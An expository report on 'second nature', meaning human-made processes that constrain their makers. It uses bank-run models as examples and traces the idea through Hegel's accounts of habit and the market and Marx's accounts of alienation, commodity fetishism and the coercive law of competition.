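# Second nature: how the unintended results of human action escape their makers' control

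## What does it mean for a human product to become a second nature?

"Second nature" is a term in philosophy and social theory for things that people have made but experience as given, such as habits, customs and institutions. Critical theorists use it more specifically for an unintended process that arises from people's own actions and then constrains those same people much as a law of nature would. Hegel and Marx laid the groundwork in the nineteenth century, and later writers have looked for such processes in markets, technology, climate change and the development of artificial intelligence.

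A bank run is a small and familiar example. Banks take deposits that customers may withdraw at any time, and they lend most of the money out for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank must cash in its loans early, at a loss. Diamond (2022), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, gives a numerical example. A hundred people deposit 1 each. The bank's loans pay 2 per unit if it holds them for two periods, but only 1 if it cashes them in after one. The bank promises each depositor either 1.28 after one period or 1.81 after two. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early. To pay them, the bank cashes in 32 units of loans, and the remaining 68 grow to 136, enough to pay the other seventy-five 1.81 each. The arrangement insures depositors against needing their money early, because those who do get 1.28 instead of the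 1 they would have had from lending directly.

Now suppose that the depositors expect everybody to withdraw after one period. The bank would owe 128 but can raise only 100, so it runs out of money after paying the seventy-eighth person in the queue. Once even 57 of the hundred withdraw, the bank can no longer give those who wait as much as 1.28, so anyone who expects that many withdrawals does best to withdraw too. If one depositor waits while the other ninety-nine withdraw, they still ask for about 127, the bank still fails, and she gets nothing. Everybody withdrawing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The calm outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, and which of the two occurs depends on what depositors expect of each other.

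Real bank runs can move very fast. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 25 percent of its deposits in one day in March 2023. They were due to withdraw another 62 percent the next day, but the authorities closed the bank first.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), uses a bank run to distinguish human affairs from the rest of nature. In Merton's fictional example, a bank is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The rumour helps to make itself true, whereas astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit. The comet belongs to *first nature*, which is whatever exists and acts without human making, including the carbon cycle and the body's instincts. Banks, deposits and the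 habit of trusting them belong to *second nature*. But for a single depositor, the run is like the comet in that she can foresee it and avoid it but cannot stop it.

### How writers use the term

In everyday speech, second nature means acquired habit. In the popular essay *The Great Conversation*, McKeown credits Cicero with the warning that habit is second nature, and gives tooth-brushing and knuckle-cracking as modern examples. Aristotle also based his account of character on habit, arguing that people become brave by doing brave things until bravery no longer takes an effort. Hegel began from habit too, but gave it a larger role in his account of freedom.

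The contemporary philosopher John McDowell uses "second nature" in a more ambitious sense, to mean the ability, acquired through upbringing, to act and believe for reasons. If nature is only what the natural sciences describe, a realm of events under laws, this ability seems to fall outside it. McDowell replies in *Mind and World* that the ability is natural to human beings because they are animals who acquire it in the ordinary course of growing up, through education and language. He offers no full theory of how this happens. *Autonomy as Second Nature* (2008) explains that he points to Aristotle's account of character formation as a model that should reassure the reader.

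In *Criticism from within Nature*, Testa retells a thought experiment of McDowell's in which wolves acquire reason. They would still have the instinct to hunt in packs, but they could now step back from it and consider doing something else. For McDowell, then, second nature frees an animal from being simply driven by its first nature.

Testa thinks this leaves out half of the matter. Children learn what counts as a reason in a particular society, and power relations in that society can shape what they learn. He therefore adds to the *inner* second nature of individuals an *outer* one, the institutions and customs they grow up with. These may express people's freedom, but they may also confront people as an alien necessity. The critical use of "second nature" starts from this second possibility, in which a human product rules its makers. Marx described this in his accounts of alienation and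 commodity fetishism, and Adorno and others developed the idea. Hogh's *Zweite Natur* draws a similar line between affirmative readings of second nature, such as McDowell's, and critical ones, such as Adorno's.

From here on, this report discusses the critical use of "second nature", which covers two different complaints. Carré (2023), in *How Critical is “Second Nature”?*, argues that the concept is not critical in itself, because one can observe that social life takes the form of habits, rules and institutions without criticising anyone. Adorno attacked the "naturalizing" of social tendencies, as when people treat the accumulation of capital as an eternal law. That complaint is about a mistaken belief. The other is about a real constraint, which can bind even people who have no mistaken beliefs about it. Depositors in a bank run, for example, already know that banks are human inventions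 and still have to queue, so a better explanation would not free them from the constraint.

A product "rules" its makers when their combined actions make one option so much better for each of them that nearly everyone chooses it, and so keeps the situation as it is. "Rules" is a figure of speech here, since a product such as a bank run has no will.

### Four tests

To find out whether markets, technologies or anything else are second nature in this sense, one needs a definition that a case can fail. A process qualifies if it passes four tests:

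1. It consists of human actions. Tools and natural forces may play a part, but the process would end if people stopped acting in certain ways.
2. Nobody intended the result. Everyone who took part was after something else.
3. The process reproduces the incentives or conditions that sustain it, so that people's actions today give them reason to act the same way tomorrow.
4. No participant can stop it alone.

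The four tests come from a long tradition, but no single author proposed this combination. Sociologists alone have given the subject many names; *What are unintended and adverse consequences?* lists providence, social forces and the heterogeneity of ends among them. In the German literature, *Verselbständigung* means a process that passes the first, third and fourth tests, called an autonomized process in English.

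Each test rules something out. An earthquake fails the first because it isn't of human making. A curfew is of human making and constrains people, but it fails the second because a government wanted it. A lawn ruined by a concert crowd passes the first two tests, and also the fourth, because no one in the crowd could have saved the grass by standing still. It fails the third because the ruined lawn gives nobody a reason to trample more. A price war fails the fourth if the largest seller could end it by raising its own prices. Nail-biting usually fails the fourth too, because although it feeds on itself, its only participant can stop. Habit in Aristotle's or Cicero's sense is therefore a different subject, though shared habits can be part of a larger process that does qualify.

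The bank run passes all four tests, with a reservation about the third. Every withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash and gives the next customer a better reason to withdraw, but this lasts for days at most, until the bank closes or finds help. An arms build-up, which Merton mentions in the same essay, can go on far longer. Two countries each believe that war is coming and counter the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles confirm the fears on both sides. The formal models address how such loops work in general and when they settle down.

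A human product can pass all four tests without being bad. A natural language passes them: people speak it, nobody designed it, each new speaker learns it because others already speak it, and no speaker can remove a verb from it. Yet few people feel oppressed by its grammar. The economist Friedrich Hayek built a defence of undirected orders on examples like this. Whether a given second nature harms the people who keep it going therefore has to be argued case by case.

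### Distinctions that are easy to lose

People often use "unintended" and "unforeseen" interchangeably, but they should not. A result is unintended if nobody aimed for it, though it may still have been obvious in advance. Friedrichs, in an essay on the privatization of force, gives the example of a carp that bites on a worm and ends up as Christmas dinner. A carp that could reflect could predict the hook and would still be tempted by the worm. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (2017), a policy paper, notes that Merton used both terms and that later writers lost the difference. It relays an argument for treating "unintended but anticipated" consequences as a separate category, since policymakers may know of them and have taken them into account.

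In Diamond's example of a bank run, a newspaper wrongly reports that a bank is in trouble. Some readers know that the story is false but withdraw their money anyway, because they expect other readers to believe it. They help cause a failure that they foresee and would much rather avoid. Merton's own account began with a false belief, though he already doubted that the truth alone would dislodge it. In Diamond's version, the people who run need not believe anything false. The second test therefore depends only on what people were trying to do. A process can be second nature even when everyone sees it happening, and accurate warnings about it may leave the incentives unchanged.

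Under the fourth test, no participant can stop the process alone, though all of them together might be able to. Depositors would end a bank panic at once if they could make a binding agreement to stay calm. Because they can't, other institutions have to stop it. Diamond discusses deposit insurance from a solvent government, which removes the reason to run, and a central bank that commits itself to lend. A bank can also suspend withdrawals, but this is less reliable because the prospect of a suspension can itself prompt people to withdraw.

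A simple model in *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) shows the limits of what joint action can achieve. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 and holds 10 in cash and a portfolio of loans. After paying out the cash, it owes 80. If the loans will bring in less than 80, the bank is insolvent and will fail even if depositors stay calm. Suppose also that a forced closure destroys a fifth of the loans' value. Loans worth 100 or more would then cover the debt even after a closure, so depositors have no reason to run. The bank's fate depends on what depositors expect of each other only if the loans are worth at least 80 but less than 100. In general, with deposits D, cash C, loans worth V and a share ρ of that value lost in closure, a self-fulfilling run is possible when D − C ≤ V < (D − C)/(1 − ρ).

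Probably few real banks fell in that middle range. Correia and colleagues reviewed some 160 years of American bank failures and found that nearly all the banks that failed, with or without runs, were already weak. Creditors recovered on average 75 percent of what failed banks owed them, which suggests the banks were insolvent unless closing them destroyed a great deal of value. The Richmond Fed, summarizing related work by the same economists, reports that the national bank regulator blamed runs for less than 2 percent of the failures it reported on between 1863 and 1937. Strong banks also suffered runs, but they usually survived because other banks lent to them, their owners put in fresh capital, or they suspended withdrawals for a while.

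This corrects the textbook story and Merton's parable, which assumes that the bank was sound. The logic of the run holds, and Correia and colleagues allow that runs may have mattered more in the very worst crises. But their evidence shows that people quite often escaped the trap, even long before the government insured deposits. "Nobody can stop it alone" is a much weaker claim than "nobody can stop it", and the stronger claim needs separate evidence.

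A machine that acts by itself is different from a social process that nobody steers. A cash machine pays out money all night with no clerk present, but it is entirely under the bank's control, since the bank can switch it off. A bank run needs no machinery, and nobody is in charge of it. When technology is involved, it may explain less than one would expect. The run on Continental Illinois in 1984 was already largely electronic, and the bank lost 30 percent of its funding in ten days. The St. Louis Fed compared that run with the much faster ones of 2023 and concluded that better technology saved smaller depositors some hours, or a day or two. The more unusual feature of 2023 was that the depositors resembled or knew one another and so moved together. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers, for example, shared the same venture capital backers.

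Whether operators control their AI systems is a separate question from whether companies control the competition to build them. A system might work for days without instructions and remain under its operator's control. Even if every system does exactly what its operator tells it, the companies building them might still be in a race that none of them can end alone.

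## Why did Hegel regard second nature as a condition of freedom?

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) held that people cannot be free without a second nature. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the bank run, in which the combined result of people's actions leaves each of them with only one sensible thing to do. But Hegel began with the habits of a single person, then extended his argument to law and custom, and finally to the market, where he found a kind of poverty that did not fit the argument well.

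### How habit frees a person

The *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences*, Hegel's outline of his whole system, describes a stage of mental life at which a person is absorbed in whatever she happens to feel or want. Repetition frees her from this absorption because, when a sensation or movement recurs often enough, she stops treating each occurrence as new and acquires a settled way of responding. She still has the feeling, but it no longer occupies her, so she can attend to other things.

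A beginner at the piano decides on a note, finds the key and presses it. After a few hundred repetitions, she only has to think of the phrase and her hands play it. She can now listen to the other musicians or try the passage more quietly, which she could not do while searching for keys. Hegel himself mentions a series of musical notes that a trained body produces "without resistance and with ease".

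Hegel accepts the old description of habit as second nature. He calls it *nature* because it works immediately, without a fresh decision, and *second* because people have produced it themselves by training their bodies and feelings.

Habit takes other forms besides skill. People who are used to frost still feel the cold but don't let it distract them. Desires also weaken when people satisfy them regularly, and Hegel considers this a more rational way to get free of them than a monk's renunciation. Even standing upright is a habit, because a man has to keep willing it but no longer notices that he does. Thinking takes practice too, and Hegel remarks that people who aren't used to it get headaches.

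Habit is mechanical, and Hegel grants that a habitual act is in one way unfree, but he sees a real lack of freedom only where the habit is bad or obstructs something else the person wants. This is a large exception, since smoking becomes automatic in much the same way as piano playing. The argument therefore shows that people need habits to do anything complicated, but not which habits make them freer.

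### Law and custom

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel calls the whole "system of right" a second nature. "Right" (*Recht*) includes property, contracts, morality, the family and the state. He argues that freedom belongs to the will as weight belongs to bodies, but that a will achieves nothing while it remains only an intention. To own a house, for example, a person needs others to respect the title. The institutions of right form a world, made by people, in which the will can accomplish something.

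Hegel writes that when people live by shared customs as a matter of course, ethical conduct becomes a second nature that replaces the impulses they were born with. Education brings about this change, which he compares to a second birth. Lumsden (2012), in *Habit, Sittlichkeit and Second Nature*, points out that discussions of habit in Hegel usually focus on the individual mind, and argues that habit matters just as much for Hegel's account of ethical life and freedom.

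For Hegel, duty restricts only people's whims, and it frees them both from their impulses and from endless brooding about what they ought to do. Someone who owes money, for example, can simply pay it back without first working out the ethics of debt.

Hegel knew that people also encounter laws as something outside them, and he even gives laws a firmer authority than the sun or the mountains. He thinks laws are compatible with freedom because people recognise them as expressing what they are. This recognition fails if lawyers turn the law into a private language, because everyone else then becomes a stranger to it and experiences a verdict as a doom imposed from outside. His defence of second nature is therefore conditional. He quotes a Pythagorean's advice to a father on how to bring up his son, "Make him a citizen of a state with good laws", and much of his argument depends on those laws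 being good.

In the same discussion of custom, Hegel warns that "a man is killed by habit". He means someone who has come to feel completely at home in life, has nothing left to struggle for and loses interest in it. Such a person dies mentally, or even physically. This is hard to reconcile with the praise of education a few lines earlier, since education too is supposed to end a person's inner struggle. Hegel seems to think habit should settle enough questions to let people act, but never all of them.

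### Results that nobody sought

People form habits partly on purpose and pass laws deliberately, but they produce much else together without intending to. Hegel's *Philosophy of History* (translated in 1953), based on lectures he gave in the 1820s, illustrates this with a man who sets fire to another man's house in revenge. He only holds a small flame to a small part of a beam, but the beam is connected to the rest of the house, and the house to its neighbours, so the fire spreads to the property of people he had no quarrel with and may kill some of them. His act is also a crime, whether or not he thought of it as one, and he is punished for it. Hegel concludes that an act may contain more than the agent intended or knew, and that it can recoil on him.

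The fire spreads because wood burns, but the man is punished because he lives among people who have laws and can judge what he did. In *Hegel, Marx and their critique of the market*, Quante traces this to Hegel's theory of action. A person acts only if she can recognise her own purpose in some description of the result. But other people can also describe the result, and they can hold her responsible for parts of it that she never wanted.

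The blaze is an unintended consequence, but it isn't second nature in the critical sense, because it burns on whether or not anyone acts and gives nobody a reason to light another. A closer comparison in the lectures is building a house. Builders use fire to melt iron, wind to fan the fire and water to drive the saws, and the finished house shuts out wind and rain. Hegel argues that people who pursue their passions likewise build a society whose laws restrain those passions.

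Hegel applied this to history as a whole, which he saw as the growth of people's awareness that they are free. Julius Caesar fought to protect his position, honour and safety against rivals who were close to defeating him. By beating them he became sole ruler of Rome, which Hegel considered a necessary step for Rome and for the world. Caesar achieved his aim but was later murdered. Hegel called this pattern the "cunning of reason". People acting on their passions advance a general idea and bear the losses, while the idea itself is unharmed.

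### Self-interest and the needs of others

Hegel's account of the market is about ordinary people rather than great figures like Caesar. He calls the sphere between the family and the state "civil society". In it, people mainly work and trade for their own benefit. According to the *Philosophy of Right*, each member is her own end and treats everybody else as a means. But she can't get what she wants without them, so she has to produce something that they want. By earning a living, she adds to the general wealth from which others earn theirs.

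Bernard Mandeville had already explored this idea in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), which describes a hive that prospers on greed and vanity and declines once its bees turn honest. Adam Smith did not share Mandeville's fondness for vice, but in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he too argued that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. Hegel refers to Smith, Jean-Baptiste Say and David Ricardo, and he admires political economy for discovering laws in an apparent mass of accidents. He compares it to the study of the solar system, where the movements look irregular until one knows the laws.

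The market also educates people. To sell their work, they must learn to be busy, to handle their materials properly and to take account of what others like. Their needs change as well. An animal needs a fixed range of things, but people come to need what their society regards as decent. Hegel sees some liberation in this because people have at least made this necessity themselves, but he observes that the demand for more comfort often starts with those who hope to profit from it.

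Yet Hegel doesn't call the result freedom. People in civil society serve one another because they have to, and they neither know nor intend the order they maintain. He considers this kind of second nature incomplete until the people living in it understand and want it.

Baumann (2022), in *Hegel on Market Laws and External Teleology*, uses this to distinguish Hegel from Smith. On her reading, Smith thinks the market works like an impartial arbiter that rewards honest effort, and he worries mainly that people may lack the honesty and frugality it requires. Hegel criticizes how the market itself works, and she finds "proto-Marxist" tendencies in his criticism.

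### Poverty in the midst of wealth

When nothing hinders civil society, its population and industry grow. Producers make the largest profits by meeting widespread needs with generally applicable methods. Those methods also split work into narrow tasks, and the people who depend on such tasks become poor, while wealth becomes concentrated among a few people. Poverty deprives these workers of things they would need to escape it, such as skills, schooling and access to the courts.

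Some of the poor become what Hegel calls a "rabble", but only when they also lose their self-respect and grow indignant at the rich, society and the government. Hegel takes their grievance seriously. He writes that nobody can claim a right against nature, but that within society poverty becomes "a wrong done to one class by another".

Hegel considers two remedies for poverty and rejects both. The rich, or public foundations, could support the poor directly, but then the poor would live without working, which violates the principle of civil society and damages their self-respect. Giving them work would increase output, but the problem is that producers already make more than people can afford to buy. Hegel draws the paradoxical conclusion that civil society, despite its excess of wealth, is not rich enough to prevent poverty. It seeks customers abroad and founds colonies, which give some of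 the poor a new start and industry a new market.

Hegel's objection to relief work, that it would add to a glut of goods, is the weaker half of this dilemma. Jean-Baptiste Say denied that a general glut could last, because production also creates the incomes that buy goods. Hegel himself wants public authorities to light streets and build bridges, and wages for that kind of work would let the poor buy goods without adding to the unsold stock. His worry about self-respect is harder to answer with money, since it concerns whether people have a recognised place in society.

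This poverty is the closest thing in Hegel to second nature in the critical sense. It arises from people's own economic activity, nobody intends it, and no single employer or worker could end it. It also partly sustains itself, because people without skills or schooling remain dependent on the kind of work that made them poor. Whether it is as incurable as Hegel suggests depends on the disputed claim about overproduction.

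Hegel expects several institutions to help. A public authority, which he calls the "police", should inspect goods, fix the prices of basic necessities where needed and look after public health. It should also supervise large industries that depend on distant events their workers cannot foresee. *Corporations*, which are officially recognised associations of people in the same trade and closer to guilds than to modern companies, go further. They train members, admit them according to skill and support them in hard times without humiliating them, because the help comes from fellow members. Membership also gives people a standing that they would otherwise try to prove by spending more and more. In a corporation they knowingly work for a common purpose, which the market had made them serve unknowingly. The state supervises the corporations so that they don't harden into castes, and it brings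 private interests into line with the common good.

This plan has a serious gap, because Hegel explicitly distinguishes a corporation's members from day labourers, who were among those most likely to need its help. He also reports that governments had recently been abolishing corporations, and he counts their abolition in England among the causes of poverty there. According to Priddat (2024), Hegel still pictured an economy of small farmers and craftsmen, which would explain his trust in guild-like bodies. But Hegel saw that the division of labour makes work so mechanical that machines can take it over, and he says little about what a corporation could do for the people those machines replace. Honneth (2022) finds more indecision and inner conflict in Hegel's concept of civil society than one would expect from such a systematic thinker.

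### Does the argument depend on providence?

Hegel told his students that God governs the world, that history carries out God's plan and that the actual world is as it ought to be. In the same lectures, he said that the rule of reason is a hypothesis in the study of history, but that philosophy proves it. For anyone who rejects that proof, it remains a hypothesis, and the historical examples do little to support it. Hegel credits reason with Caesar's victory but attributes much of the ruin in history to chance, so it is difficult to imagine an event that would count against the hypothesis.

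Much of Hegel's argument holds without the hypothesis of providence. Practice frees a pianist's attention whether or not history has a goal, and ordinary incentives are enough to make self-interested people useful to each other. But neither guarantees a good outcome. The arsonist's neighbours lose their homes, and Hegel mentions no later benefit that makes up for it. Without providence, we have to judge each institution by how it treats the people who live under it, as Hegel does with the market.

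Quante thinks that the providential reading misrepresents Hegel. Many interpreters have supposed that Hegel's "idea" is a kind of giant agent that moves people like a puppeteer. Quante calls this interpretation "defamatory" and proposes to think of the idea as a grammar. Speakers follow a grammar without thinking about it, and it structures their sentences without being a speaker itself. On this reading, philosophers can find a rational structure in the market that buyers and sellers miss, and nobody has to be directing it. Hegel's remark that he was translating the language of religion into that of philosophy gives the proposal some support.

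It does not fully remove the difficulty. People can tell lies in perfect grammar, so an intelligible structure need not be a good one. Quante himself attributes to Hegel the assumption that lower forms of social life are preliminary stages of a more complex whole, and Hegel still needs this assumption to present the hardship of the market as part of something better.

Quante argues that Hegel and Marx had almost the same theory of action. Both believed that the market produces a seemingly purposeful order that no participant intends, and both saw the suffering it caused, but Marx considered this order a perversion of reason. Hegel thought that some alienation was unavoidable in social life and that full reconciliation was possible only in art, religion and philosophy, whereas Marx wanted to achieve it in society itself. Hegel also trusted law, morality and institutions such as the corporations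 to restrain the market, while Marx expected the attitudes people acquire in the market to undermine all of these restraints.

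## How, in Marx's account, do people come to be ruled by what they produce?

Karl Marx (1818–1883) spent more than twenty years trying to explain why people lose control of what they produce together. His early writings mostly describe the loss. By the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he also had a mechanism, in which competing firms force one another to keep cutting their costs.

The phrase "second nature" plays little part in Marx's account. In the passages discussed below, he writes of an "alien power", "fate" and "coercive laws". The label came mostly from later writers, who had some reason to use it. Bavaresco, Iber and Lara (2020), in *Segunda natureza em Hegel e Marx*, warn that second nature, as Hegel conceives it, gives freedom stability but also tends to deny freedom, because it is even firmer than first nature. *‘Second Nature’ in Hegel and Marx* follows the idea from Hegel's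 account of habit to Marx's thesis that society has a "natural history". In the preface to *Capital*, Marx explains that he views economic development as natural history and therefore does not hold individual capitalists responsible for the relations that made them what they are.

### From a foreign product to a foreign power

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx starts with workers who own neither their tools nor the things they make. Whatever they produce adds to their employer's capital, on which they depend for their next job. Marx calls this condition *alienation*, in which people face their own activity or product as a foreign power. He compares it to religion, where the more people attribute to God, the less they keep for themselves.

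Marx argues that workers are alienated from their product and from the activity of making it, since they work only to earn a living and feel at home only when they are not working. They are also alienated from their "species-being", his term for the human ability to produce freely and consciously, even for the sake of beauty. Finally, they are alienated from other people. Musto argues in *Alienation Redux* that Marx extended a problem of philosophy, religion and politics to material production, and showed that people had to understand alienation in production before they could overcome it in those other areas.

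Marx also claims that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. Real wages in industrial countries have since risen many times over, so the claim is wrong if he meant absolute poverty. His argument about control does not depend on this claim, because a well-paid worker may have no more say over the product than a badly paid one.

In 1844, Marx still thought that somebody was in charge. He asked who the alien product belongs to, ruled out the gods and nature, and concluded that it could only belong to another human being. In this account, the master rules the worker through the product. This doesn't explain why the masters, too, might have little choice about what they do.

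In *The German Ideology*, written with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46, Marx traces people's loss of control over what they produce to the division of labour. Each person has an occupation and can't leave it without losing a livelihood. People in different occupations depend on one another but never agreed on how to cooperate, so the combined result of their work seems to come from outside. Marx describes it as "an objective power above us, growing out of our control". His main example is trade, which is only the exchange of people's products, yet shifts in supply and demand can ruin whole nations.

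Marx adds that people have imagined this pressure as a dirty trick played by the "universal spirit", when it was really the world market. He is mocking Hegel's cunning of reason. Marx sees no higher purpose in the combined result of people's actions, and he expects that result to lose its power over them once they regulate production in common.

The division of labour subjects people to supply and demand only when separate producers decide on their own what to make and find out afterwards, in the market, whether anyone wants it. A monastery also divides its work, but the monks are not subject to supply and demand, because somebody assigns the tasks.

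Marx worked this out in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he filled in 1857–58. Economists claimed that self-interest serves the general interest. Marx replies that one could just as well conclude that self-interested people get in one another's way. He thinks both conclusions overlook that private interests already depend on the society in which people have them. A weaver, for example, wants money because everything she needs has a price. To get money she has to make cloth for sale, and by selling it and buying what she needs, she helps maintain a market on which other people must also sell. In pursuing her private interest, she therefore helps reproduce the conditions that gave her this interest, which is close to the third of the four tests for second nature.

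According to the same notebooks, individuals' "own collisions with one another produce an alien social power standing above them". Economic crises show what this could mean. In barter, each party gives one good and receives another in the same act. Money splits the exchange into a sale and a purchase, so a baker who sells her bread can keep the money instead of buying a coat. If many sellers do this at once, goods pile up unsold, although nobody wanted a slump. This also answers Say's argument that a glut cannot last, because people need not spend their income straight away. Marx claims only that money makes crises possible, since whether they happen depends on further conditions.

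In patriarchal and feudal societies, people depended on particular persons, such as a lord. Money dissolved these older ways of life and made people personally independent but dependent on things, since each person now carries the bond with society "in his pocket". Marx does not regret the older ways of life, and he considers this new condition a necessary stage on the way to a society of free individuals.

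Zoubir finds that Marx also changed what he meant by alienation. In 1844 Marx took a philosophical standpoint outside economics and used the word to mean that private property inhibits human powers. In the *Grundrisse* he used it to describe economic relations, including the subordination of workers and independent producers to capital or money. The later meaning is easier to test, because one can find out whether someone depends on a market without first settling what human nature is.

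### Relations between people in the form of things

Marx writes in the *Grundrisse* that money is hard to understand because a relation between individuals appears as a metal or a stone. A gold coin can buy a coat only because other people will accept the coin, but the gold itself seems to have this ability.

In the first chapter of *Capital*, he extends the point to everything that people make for sale and calls it *commodity fetishism*, after the worship of objects that believers think have powers of their own. A tailor and a linen weaver who never meet are still related, because each works to meet the other's needs. But their relation is visible only when their products exchange at a certain rate, say one coat for twenty yards of linen. The rate then seems to be a physical property of the coats and linen, like their weight.

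Fetishism is partly a mistake, but Marx does not think people could end it by thinking more clearly. Independent producers really do relate to one another through their products, and the rate at which those products exchange determines whether a weaver can make a living. Marx compares the discovery of what lies behind exchange value to the discovery that air consists of several gases, which left the atmosphere as it was. A weaver who had read *Capital* would still have to sell her linen at the going price. Georg Lukács later widened the idea of fetishism into a theory of reification.

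The fourth chapter of *Capital Volume One* turns from commodities to capital by comparing two uses of money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The farmer wanted the clothes, so the sequence ends when she has them. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, and Marx calls the increment ΔM, here £10, *surplus-value*. The merchant begins and ends with money, so the exchange makes sense only if the amount has grown. But £110 is as limited as £100, and anyone who wanted more money before has the same reason to want more now. The end of each round is therefore the start of the next, and the sequence has no natural limit.

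Marx calls value in this process an "automatic subject" in the German text, which the older English translation renders as "automatically active character". He writes that value expands by its own movement and "lays golden eggs", while the capitalist is merely "capital personified".

Taken literally, this is the kind of fetishism Marx had criticised three chapters earlier, since money does not invest itself. The formula shows that the pursuit of money for its own sake has no built-in stopping point, but not that anyone has to pursue it. The merchant could stop at £110 and buy a house. In this chapter Marx attributes her persistence to a "boundless greed after riches", which she may not have. He needs a different argument to show that even a capitalist without greed must carry on.

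### Competition as an external compulsion

Marx makes that argument in the twelfth chapter of *Capital Volume One*, using an example in old English money, in which a shilling is worth 12 pence. A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour working day. Each article uses up materials and equipment worth 6 pence, and an hour's labour adds another 6 pence, so the article is worth 12 pence. The worker's daily wage is 5 shillings, or 60 pence.

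One capitalist now finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Marx assumes that a commodity's value depends on the labour needed to make it, a view known as the *labour theory of value*. A day's work therefore still adds 72 pence, but spread over twice as many articles, or 3 pence each. With 6 pence for materials, each of the innovator's articles embodies only 9 pence of value. Its market value is still 12 pence, because that depends on the labour time producers normally need. But the innovator has twice as many articles to sell and can find buyers for them all only by lowering the price. He sells at 10 pence, which is less than his rivals charge but more than the 9 pence of value in each article.

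Marx's 12 and 9 pence are labour values. The capitalist's outlay on materials and wages is lower, falling from 11 to 8½ pence per article. The table shows a day's results per worker, in pence, calculated from Marx's figures, and adds a rival who matches the new price without changing his method.

| Situation | Articles | Materials and wages | Price per article | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
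| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 132 | 12 | 144 | 12 |
| The innovator sells at 10 | 24 | 204 | 10 | 240 | 36 |
| A rival matches the price with the old method | 12 | 132 | 10 | 120 | −12 |
| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 204 | 9 | 216 | 12 |

The innovator triples his profit. His rivals, who had been making a profit, now lose 12 pence a day for each worker if they match his price, and lose their customers if they don't. They must adopt the new method or close. Once they have all adopted it, the price falls to 9 pence and everyone's profit returns to 12 pence, but each capitalist must now make twice as many articles per worker to earn it. Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition".

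The rivals don't have to be greedy, because a capitalist who only wants to keep his workshop open must respond to the price of 10 pence in the same way. Jon Elster later demanded that social theorists explain large outcomes through the choices of individuals, and this example meets that demand more clearly than the talk of an automatic subject.

The example also contains an unintended result for workers and capitalists in general. If the article is something workers buy, such as shirts, making it cheaper reduces what it costs to keep a worker alive. Marx supposes that productivity rises across the trades that make what workers buy, so that the value of a day's wage falls from 5 shillings to 3. A day's work still adds 6 shillings, so the capitalist's share rises from 1 shilling to 3, even if workers consume as much as before. Marx points out that the shirt manufacturer, who only wanted to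 sell more shirts, need not have intended this result.

The process meets all four tests. It consists of people investing, working and buying. No firm that adopted the new method wanted the extra profit to disappear, and the new price pushes every firm to look for another improvement. No firm can stop the process by refusing to take part. The example depends on conditions that don't always hold. A patent can keep rivals from copying the method for years, and firms in a cartel can agree not to undercut one another. Buyers, including workers, pay 9 pence for the article instead of 12.

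### The treadmill

Higher productivity could give people more free time, but Marx observes that capitalists do not raise productivity for that purpose. A worker who becomes ten times as productive may still work 12 hours and make 1,200 articles instead of 120, or even work 14 hours and make 1,400.

Moishe Postone built much of *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) on this observation. He describes a treadmill on which a firm that raises its productivity gains an advantage only until the new method becomes standard. The higher level of productivity is then the minimum for everyone, and an hour of labour creates no more value than before. Society becomes richer in goods, but it has to produce ever more of them to create the same amount of value. Postone traces this compulsion to the form that labour takes when people work to obtain the products of others, rather than to capitalists as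 a group, and it binds capitalists and workers alike.

The treadmill does not depend on the labour theory of value, though the claim about value does. Suppose that everyone uses the new method and the price is 9 pence. One employer passes on the gain as leisure by halving the working day to 6 hours for the same daily wage. Each worker now makes 12 articles a day, which sell for 108 pence. Materials and wages come to 132 pence, so the employer loses 24 pence a day per worker. He cannot shorten the day unless his competitors do too or his workers accept lower pay.

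This weaker version leaves more room for change than Postone's description suggests. A legal limit on hours applies to all competitors in a country at once, and working hours in industrial countries have fallen considerably since Marx's day. People have therefore taken part of the gain as free time, though seldom because a single firm chose to shorten hours.

### Mute compulsion

Workers also face a compulsion that is easier to overlook than a threat of violence. In *Capital*, Marx writes that once capitalism exists, "the mute compulsion of economic relations" normally keeps workers in line without force. Mau (2021), in *‘The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations’*, bases a theory of power on this phrase. Theorists usually explain how capitalism lasts by pointing to violence and to ideology, which shapes people's ideas. Both act on people directly. Mau argues that economic power acts on them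 indirectly, by changing the material surroundings on which their lives depend.

An overseer had to threaten a slave with punishment, whereas an employer can decline to hire. Wage workers may leave any particular employer, but because they own no land or workshop, they have to work for another. Mau adds that this holds only if the people around them also lack such property. If a factory worker's relatives had a farm that could feed her, she could turn down a bad wage.

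Mau calls this relation between classes vertical, and the competition among producers horizontal. He criticises Postone and similar theorists for often treating class as secondary. He argues that production for the market becomes general only where most people have to sell their labour, so the horizontal compulsion presupposes the vertical one. But the vertical compulsion is not enough to produce the horizontal one, because depriving workers of land and tools would not by itself create competing firms. A workers' cooperative has no capitalist owner but still faces horizontal compulsion. If it makes articles by the old method at 11 pence, it too is in trouble when the market price falls to 10. Unemployment benefits ease the vertical compulsion by making it easier to refuse a bad job, but they do nothing for a firm with high costs.

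Mau also explains why this kind of power tends to grow with use. Capitalists reorganise work to raise profits, which can leave workers knowing only one small step of a process, a skill of little use outside the workshop. Modern transport lets firms divide production among several countries and move it if workers or governments cause difficulties. People who wanted to produce in some other way would then have to take over a global supply chain, when a single factory might once have been enough. Marx and Mau both emphasise that capitalism thus produces conditions that it first had to find or create by force.

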